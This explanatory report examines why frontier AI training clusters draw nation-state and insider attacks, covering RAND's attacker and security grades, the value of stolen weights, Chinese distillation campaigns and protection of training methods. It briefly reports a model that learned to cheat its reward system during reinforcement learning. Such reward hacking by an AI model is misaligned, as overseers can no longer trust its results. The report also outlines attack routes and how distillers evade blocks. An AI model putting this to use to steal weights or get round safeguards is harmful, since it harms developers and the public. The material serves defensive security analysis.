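# Why frontier AI training clusters attract nation-state and insider attacks

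## What a frontier training cluster contains and how its security is rated

A frontier training cluster is a site, or a group of linked sites, where tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips work as one machine to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Outsiders may therefore want to steal what a cluster holds, or to stop its expensive machinery. The usual terms for grading attackers and the defences against them come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND, a US non-profit research organisation.

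### The parts of a cluster

The chips that do the arithmetic of training are called accelerators. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater sites, where 72 GPUs share memory inside one rack and a single site holds hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The buildings have two storeys to keep the chips closer together, because distance slows the traffic between them. That traffic runs over the fabric, the internal high-speed network that joins the accelerators. During training, one slow link in the fabric can leave the rest of the chips idle.

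*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone consists of the accelerators and fabric. The storage zone holds raw data, prepared data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and training state that let an interrupted run resume. Users, administrators and incoming data pass through the access zone, which connects the site to the internet and to the company's other networks. Administrators configure and monitor everything else from the management zone.

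Operators can't restart thousands of servers by hand, so each server has a baseboard management controller. This small separate processor can switch the server off and on, change how it starts up and replace its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), whatever the main operating system is doing. A management network links these controllers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the documentation for its DGX SuperPOD clusters, lists one network for computation, another for storage, and an Ethernet network with a separate segment for this "out-of-band" management traffic. An intruder who controls the management network can control every server at once.

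The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 megawatts of electricity in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and about 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a little over threefold a year.

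Nearly all of that power turns into heat. At Fairwater, pipes carry hot liquid out of the building to be chilled, then return it to the GPUs. Industrial control systems run the pumps, chillers and power supply, and an attacker who disables these systems can halt a training run without touching the GPUs.

### One training run, from data to weights

A training run begins with data and code, both of which come from outside the cluster. Companies scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. Engineers then clean it, record where it came from and convert it into tokens, the short pieces of text or other material that a model processes. The prepared collection is worth more than the raw material because other companies can scrape the same web pages but would have to repeat the selection. It enters the cluster through data transfer machines in the access zone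 and is kept in the storage zone.

The training code comes from developers' computers and shared repositories, and a copy runs on the cluster. The code contains the company's algorithmic insights, which are methods or design knowledge that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) judges these insights much harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, messages and researchers' memories.

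Training itself is a loop. Each accelerator runs a slice of the data through the model and calculates a gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The accelerators exchange and combine their gradients over the fabric. They then all apply the same update, subtracting a small multiple of the combined gradient from the weights, which tends to reduce the error, and repeat the process with fresh data. Throughout, the live weights sit in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. They are harder to protect there than in storage, where encryption is routine, because a chip has to be able to read the numbers it is computing with.

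Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that the failure of a single server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. To guard against this, operators frequently save checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy of the model at that moment. A company therefore has something close to its next model in storage well before it announces anything, and a thief can steal a checkpoint before the run ends.

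Training begins with pre-training, the first long pass over the data. Microsoft says its sites also support fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), evaluation and synthetic data generation. These stages use an existing version of the weights and often produce another, so copies accumulate.

The training cluster produces the weights and holds the most complete set of checkpoints, but after training there are usually copies elsewhere too. RAND considers five environments in which a company may have to protect the weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service that customers query, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) added that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice Thiergart expected to fade.

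### How it differs from an ordinary data centre

Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, contrasts a traditional data centre, which runs millions of separate applications for many customers, with Fairwater, which runs "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". An ordinary enterprise data centre might hold a company's email, payroll, website and customer records, some of it sensitive but much of it of little interest to an outsider. Operators can isolate these systems from one another, so an intruder who breaks into one still has to break into the next, and an outage in one leaves the others running. A training job is harder to divide this way because its accelerators constantly exchange results and share the same storage, and because most of its value lies in a single set of numbers, the model's weights.

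A conventional data centre can become a frontier AI site. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and the company converted it for frontier AI in early 2025. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the conversion raises the site's power from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Epoch AI cautions that an operator may divide a large AI site among many workloads, and Guo and Tomlinson describe centres where several customers share accelerators. Value is most concentrated where one laboratory trains one model across a whole cluster.

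### What security protects, and from whom

A threat model specifies what an owner is protecting, from whom, and against which kinds of attack. One example is "Keep the weights from a foreign intelligence service that may have recruited an employee." "Keep the cluster secure" is too vague to be a threat model, because an engineer couldn't tell from it which defenses are needed.

That recruited employee is an insider. The term covers anyone with authorised access, including contractors and suppliers' staff, who misuses it or is used by others. Guo and Tomlinson include people who expose a model by accident. They also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, because an agent working inside the cluster has access much like an employee's.

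Security engineers classify possible harms by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft named after the top grade on RAND's scale, adopts all three as goals for protecting a frontier laboratory's critical assets.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy an asset. An intruder who copies a checkpoint out of storage breaches confidentiality, even though the original stays in place and training continues undisturbed. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration. Integrity means that nobody has altered the asset without permission. Someone who slips corrupted examples into the training data breaches integrity, and the company may end up with a faulty model that it believes is sound. Availability means that the owner can use the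 asset when it is needed. An attack on the power or cooling controls breaches availability, even if no files leave the site.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Nevo and colleagues studied one part of this problem, the theft of weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. They included a route if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it emerging but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

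The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code (sometimes through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it), compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an outsider trains a second model on the first one's outputs to copy its abilities. The remaining four are unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping; physical entry; compromise of suppliers; and human intelligence, which ranges from bribery and extortion to placing a candidate in a job. Strong defences against one category do not make up for weak defences against another, so a cluster with excellent software security is still exposed to a technician who takes a bribe.

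RAND defined five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to show which attackers could use which routes. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker grade of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions in full. The sizes below are rough upper limits for a single operation, and the measures are a small selection from each level's benchmark.

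| Grade | Attacker (OC) | Size of one operation | Protection (SL) | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days, $1,000 | Can likely thwart amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure | Can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals | Weights on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
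| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Can likely thwart syndicates or insiders | Insider-threat programme, restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million, vast infrastructure and state resources | Can likely thwart most standard state operations | Hardware limits on the rate of data leaving, four independent layers |
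| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years of work, $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND reserves its top attacker grade for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. Such an operation has roughly 1,000 people, whose expertise in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations is years ahead of anything public. It can spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. Unlike the criminal gang at OC3, it also has a state that gives it legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

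Insiders share a grade with crime syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 therefore leaves insiders out of its threat model, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The grades are cumulative, so a state at OC4 or OC5 can do whatever attackers at lower grades can, including working through an employee.

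RAND derived the levels from the attack vectors. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker grade, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and RAND generally added a defence against a vector at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest grades and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could leave all eight uncovered. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

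Neither scale measures how likely an attack is. A feasibility score roughly estimates whether one operation, once under way, could use a given route against an average technology company with SL1 protection. It doesn't account for how many operations attackers launch, which greatly affects the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed about 64% of the time. Under the OC4 definition, the leading cyber states can each run more than 100 such operations a year, but that figure covers all their targets and doesn't show how many are AI companies.

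A rating also applies only to the threats in its threat model. RAND left out sabotage and the theft of training methods, so a cluster could meet a high level for protecting its weights and still be easy to disrupt. Later work has extended the scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply them to algorithmic insights, using 44 attack vectors instead of 38, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 design for sites that run finished models. The grades are now widely used in discussions of the leading laboratories. According to EconoTimes, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), reviewers recently placed both companies at or just below level three of a five-level scale.

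Whether a training cluster needs the upper security levels depends on who is likely to attack it. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a comparison of existing standards with the needs of training clusters, that an "unprecedented concentration of value" makes capable states and sophisticated insiders part of the threat model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists potential thieves of closed models ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. States also break into ordinary companies, so the claim must be that gathering weights, methods and machinery in one place attracts a class of attacker, and a level of effort, that an ordinary data centre seldom faces. This is true only if a cluster's contents are worth a great deal to someone other than their owner, and if attacking the cluster is a better way to get or destroy them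 than the alternatives.

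## What stolen model weights are worth

A company training a frontier model pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers' salaries, and nearly all of that spending goes into producing one set of numbers, the model's weights. RAND concentrated on weights because someone who copies them gets the finished product without paying for the work. A rival who wants to rebuild a model needs all of the computing power, training data and improvements in method, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and enough chips to run it.

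### What a model costs to make

In 2024, RAND quoted estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and clusters have since grown many times larger. A run today might use 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 216 million accelerator-hours, which would cost about $650 million at an assumed $3 an hour. With 300,000 accelerators, it would cost nearly $2 billion.

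Before the final run, researchers train smaller models to find out which designs and data mixtures are worth scaling up, and they abandon many of them. Long runs also go wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February after finding that the model was learning to cheat its reward system. On the 100,000-accelerator cluster in the example above, three days would cost about $22 million. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

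The price of a final training run excludes the research and trial experiments that came before it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put that price at $5.6 million for its V3 model. A thief who takes a model's weights also benefits from the earlier work, including the failed experiments, because it helped the developer arrive at the final version.

Stealing a model's weights lets a rival catch up once. The weights are the result of one research programme, and a thief who wants next year's model still needs researchers, data, training methods and a cluster. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the strongest claim for the value of stolen weights, but it goes too far in arguing that an adversary who steals them matches "your trillions of dollars" and decades of work.

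### What a thief can do with the weights

The thief's most immediate gain is a model without its maker's restrictions. Besides training their models to refuse dangerous requests, AI companies run classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block prohibited ones. The classifiers stay on the company's servers, so the thief doesn't have to use them. Anthropic's Fable 5, which is open to the public, has the same weights as its Mythos 5, which is open only to invited partners, but Fable has broader classifiers. Anyone who copied Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos.

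A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The same is true of stolen models. The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, though it treats only one as a certain example of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

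A stolen copy is also private, whereas a company can learn a lot about the people who use its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to run phishing campaigns, sort stolen data and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group was targeting, disrupted the operation and shared what it had learned with the authorities.

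In another case, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, which Anthropic judged likely to be linked to the Chinese military, thought it was using Moonshot's own model. It submitted surveillance data on a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An intelligence service that runs its own copy of the weights doesn't risk exposing its requests to the model's developer, and nobody can cut off its access.

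An intelligence service that stole a model's weights would probably value its hacking ability most. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model to find and repair flaws in important software. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could keep the flaws secret and use them as zero-days.

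Weaker models have already changed what small groups can do. Anthropic reports that individual operators ran hacking campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed several skilled people. In one break-in, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. All the hacking cases in that report involved models below the Fable and Mythos class.

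A rival laboratory could also continue training the model on its own data, or use it as a teacher for its own models. It would see the model's full reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Makers now hide much of this reasoning from customers because it is such good training material. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it.

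The stolen model could also help with research. Anthropic says Alibaba's staff used Claude to build reinforcement learning tasks and study new model architectures. With stolen weights, they could have done the same work on a stronger model without Anthropic monitoring them.

It is less clear how much the weights reveal about how the model was built. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the dimensions of each block of weights, which show how the parts connect. The training data and the sequence of training stages are much harder to recover, so a thief who wants those has to look for documents, code or people who know the methods.

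### What the thief still needs

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it, and the number of chips needed depends on the model's size and how heavily the thief wants to use it. The leading US laboratories don't publish the sizes of their newest models, but if a stolen model has 2 trillion weights, at one byte per weight it fills 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An NVIDIA H100, a common accelerator released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them can hold the weights with no memory to spare.

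Each session with the model also needs memory to store intermediate results for the text so far. Four standard servers with eight H100s each provide 2,560 gigabytes, which leaves 560 for sessions after the weights are loaded. If a long session takes 5 gigabytes, the servers can handle 112 sessions at once.

Serving more users takes more copies of the model. Running 10,000 sessions at once takes 90 copies, or 2,880 accelerators, and a million sessions take about 286,000 accelerators. These figures account only for memory, so the thief will need more accelerators if they can't compute fast enough to run 112 sessions per copy.

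An espionage service could run a stolen model on a few racks of equipment, while a company offering it to the public would need something close to a frontier cluster. Running a model costs far less than training it. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost of running a model like GPT-4 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, because US export controls limit what its companies can buy. Anthropic's *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the shortage as decisive, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls. But its paper also shows that Chinese companies could find enough chips to run a stolen model. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Even at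 $50,000 per accelerator, that sum would buy 50,000 accelerators, about 17 times the number needed for 10,000 sessions.

Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power gives them a stronger reason to want stolen weights. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a few hundred copies of it, so theft would let a laboratory skip the step that the shortage constrains most. The shortage would still limit how many people could use the stolen model.

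The thief also needs software that splits the model across many chips and schedules the requests. Free programs do this for open-weight models, but engineers would have to adapt them to an unfamiliar architecture. The engineers might also have to convert the weights to run on NVIDIA hardware if the owner trained the model on Google's or Amazon's chips. A laboratory that already serves its own large models has people who can do this. A criminal gang probably doesn't, and might find it easier to sell the file or demand a ransom for it.

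### How quickly the weights lose value

Stolen weights might seem a poor investment because better models appear every few months. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by August its staff were using a model that appeared to be stronger. If a theft took a year to plan, the public could have stopped wanting the model by the time it was stolen.

The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief wants the model for. A rival laboratory that is six months behind gains only those six months, because it would have reached the same level without the theft. It can sell a better product in the meantime, but that advantage soon disappears. The benefit of doing research with the stronger model lasts longer, because the findings go into the laboratory's own next model. A thief who takes a checkpoint before the public release gains extra time, and one who remains undetected inside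 the network can come back for the successor.

Stolen weights are also likely to lose value for hacking as defenders use the same model to find and fix the same flaws. This takes time, though, and many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei worried that capable models might help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a model that can give such help remains dangerous long after its maker has replaced it.

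### Whether open-weight models are good enough

An attacker might not need to steal weights if a free model is nearly as good. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* put the best US models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Amodei wrote in July that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of the US frontier, though not level with it.

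Chinese companies have released many of the leading open-weight models, so these estimates roughly indicate how far open-weight models trail the best US models. But Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models. The best model that anyone can download may therefore be further behind the best US model than the best Chinese model is.

For many purposes, the gap of a few months between open-weight and frontier models hardly matters. Someone who wants an unmonitored coding assistant or help writing fraudulent emails can legally download an open-weight model. Ordinary criminals therefore have much less reason to break into a cluster, unless they hope to sell the weights or extort money from the owner.

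For a state, a few months can matter a great deal if a model gains an important new ability in that time. Mythos Preview was an example in software security. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a machine gun. A state that is behind in such a period can't find the same software flaws as its rival, and its own systems may contain flaws that the rival already knows about.

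Stolen weights are worth more to a laboratory that is further behind. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. If that policy succeeded, stealing one model would save a rival laboratory a year or two of work instead of a few months.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

Chinese laboratories already get much of what they want from US models through distillation, which requires only asking the models questions and keeping the answers. The policy researcher Helen Toner explained in written testimony to the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions (Toner, 2026). The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model without permission. LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects to calling even this "model theft",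 because the developer doesn't break into anyone's systems or download the weights.

The main official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

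The methods are closer to fraud than to hacking. The companies send requests through the model makers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and proxy services called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a maker blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The companies check the quality of the answers in case the maker has deliberately made them worse.

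According to the agencies, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company acquired in this way. But some of the dates in their account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, and gives the period as late 2024 to mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

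In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and published totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
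| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The counts depend on Anthropic's judgement of who was behind each account. China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called similar White House claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

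If these figures are roughly right, distillation is cheap, works well enough for companies to do it on a huge scale, and carries much less risk than breaking into a US data centre. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a laboratory can gain a great deal from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The experiments also suggest that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

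But distillation gives a weaker result than theft. The distiller needs chips to train its own model, and that model learns only from the answers it has seen. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of US models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Distillers also face the maker's safeguards, which a thief with the weights could avoid. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to older or less protected models.

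Collecting data for distillation is also becoming harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI tested internally how often an attacker could extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation. O'Shei reports that the success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test covered only hidden reasoning, and a distiller can still collect ordinary answers.

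According to a commentary in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the US government probably can't do much about the proxy market because the market is sophisticated and profitable. The commentary argues that the government's export controls on Mythos and Fable, which it has since dropped, would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by preventing everyone from using the models.

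Closing off distillation could make theft more attractive. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), China is trying to make up for its shortage of computing power by obtaining or making more chips, by industrial espionage, and by distillation. If chip controls tighten and distillation yields less, espionage becomes more valuable, since Chinese laboratories will want frontier capabilities as much as before.

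This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening. An AI company can distil a model with a few thousand fake accounts, whereas stealing weights from a well-defended cluster probably takes an intelligence service. The Chinese government probably knows about the distillation, according to the agencies, but it wouldn't necessarily steal weights for the companies.

### Models that laboratories hold back

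Distillation requires querying the model, and laboratories don't give the public access to everything they build. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed an unreleased "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff use both models heavily for coding, autonomous agent work and generating data, and the company has no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic calls it one of many exploratory versions, and its improvement over Mythos is smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. At the time, OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, but it has since released Astra.

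Not releasing a model keeps it from people who would misuse it, but also makes its weights more valuable to a thief. A released model is worth somewhat less to steal because rivals can rent it, distil it or wait for open-weight models to catch up. If the model is unreleased, they can only wait, and the wait is longer. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the best public model, and a laboratory's internal model is four months ahead of the public one, stealing the internal model saves a rival ten months.

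Restricting access to a model only partly protects it from distillation if a public model shares its weights. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data taken from Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Moonshot could therefore learn from the model underlying Mythos 5, except for whatever Fable 5's classifiers blocked.

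Model 2 has no public version, so an outsider who wants it has to get into the systems that hold its weights or recruit someone with access. Before disclosing Model 2, Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers" and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

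## What training methods and unpublished results are worth

A thief who steals a model's weights gets one model, but the methods used to train it would also help a rival build the next one. A researcher can explain some of these methods in a single conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the practical details of making an idea work in their definition of algorithmic insights, but exclude raw data and general machine learning knowledge that is public.

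### Three insights that are now public

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. Earlier models read text one token at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

Another insight is how to divide a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra computing power into larger models, with a smaller increase in training data. Two years later, the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model found that the model and its data should grow in equal proportion, a rule that anyone can repeat in one sentence.

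Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes after pre-training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who stole this method before its publication would have gained a way to make every later model more useful, rather than a model itself.

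An insight may fit into a few lines, far less than the 2,000 gigabytes a file of weights may fill. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting how fast data can leave a server, one of RAND's main defences for weights, would not prevent such leaks.

Some insights are too large to memorise, such as a complete training pipeline, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. But RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

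Some insights are easier for outsiders to see than others. Rivals soon noticed that some models reason step by step before answering, and could start copying the idea. But a trick that keeps a long training run stable may leave no trace in the finished model. Knowledge of which approaches failed, which RAND's experts also thought important, may leave no trace either.

### How much computing power an insight saves

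Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, according to the estimate RAND cites. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which RAND rounds to threefold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

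If a training run costs C today, the same result will cost C × 2^(−m/8) after m months of progress. Suppose a laboratory is 16 months behind in its methods and plans a $1 billion run. Sixteen months is two halvings, so stealing all the missing insights would let it get the same result for about $250 million. The laboratory would probably still spend the $1 billion and train a better model.

Newer estimates disagree about the rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design, at several sizes, and extrapolated the results to 2023 training budgets. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in the estimate behind RAND's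 figure. At their rate of about 2.1 times a year, the $1 billion run would cost about $370 million after 16 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Their estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency is higher than earlier estimates, though they consider it broadly consistent with them.

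The size of the cluster available to a thief may matter more than the average rate. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets gives a 352-fold advantage, but that is a long extrapolation because their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. If it is roughly right, the same secret is worth far more to a laboratory with a large cluster than to one without.

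The gains from stolen improvements also overlap, so a thief who combines several will probably save less than multiplying their separate gains suggests. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combination delivered only 7.9-fold.

These experiments cover methods from before 2024 and leave out recent work on reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computing power would, although such models cost more to run. One insight of that size equals more than two years of average progress at the rate they calculate.

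### How RAND would protect insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their framework with help from 20 experts. Two weeks before a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, they asked participants to rate how feasible each attack was and how well each defence would work. Ten then met in person over two days, and ten contributed remotely. RAND also held eight 45-minute interviews. It compared the attack and defence ratings to find where a proposed security level was too weak or too strict.

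Most participants worked in security, and the published list of their expertise has only one entry for AI research. The study is therefore better evidence about how insights leak than about how secrecy would affect research. RAND also did not try to estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would cause.

RAND added six attack vectors to the 38 in its earlier work on model weights: former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Five of the six involve watching, listening to or recruiting people.

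The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker, including amateurs. They gave the same rating to several routes that depend on carelessness, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A state can run a more patient operation than an amateur, but neither needs a zero-day if an employee will discuss the work at a conference.

RAND proposes compartmentalisation, which means dividing the company's knowledge so that few people have all of it. It defined five insight security levels, matched to the same attacker grades as the levels for weights, with stricter separation at each level.

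| Level | How the company separates its insights | Examples of other added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No compartments; any logged-in employee may be able to read the research | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Codenamed compartments with access lists and logged transfers | No personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
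| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two-person access, rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments | Government-style vetting, no remote work |

RAND illustrates the security levels with an imaginary Dr Chen, a data researcher who needs to know how a new training recipe responds to different kinds of data. The recipe would save hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. At level 2, the head of the other team sends a summary instead.

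At level 3, a researcher cleared for the recipe prepares a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system flags the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrative office, a security officer reviews the reply, and someone delivers it by hand on a storage device.

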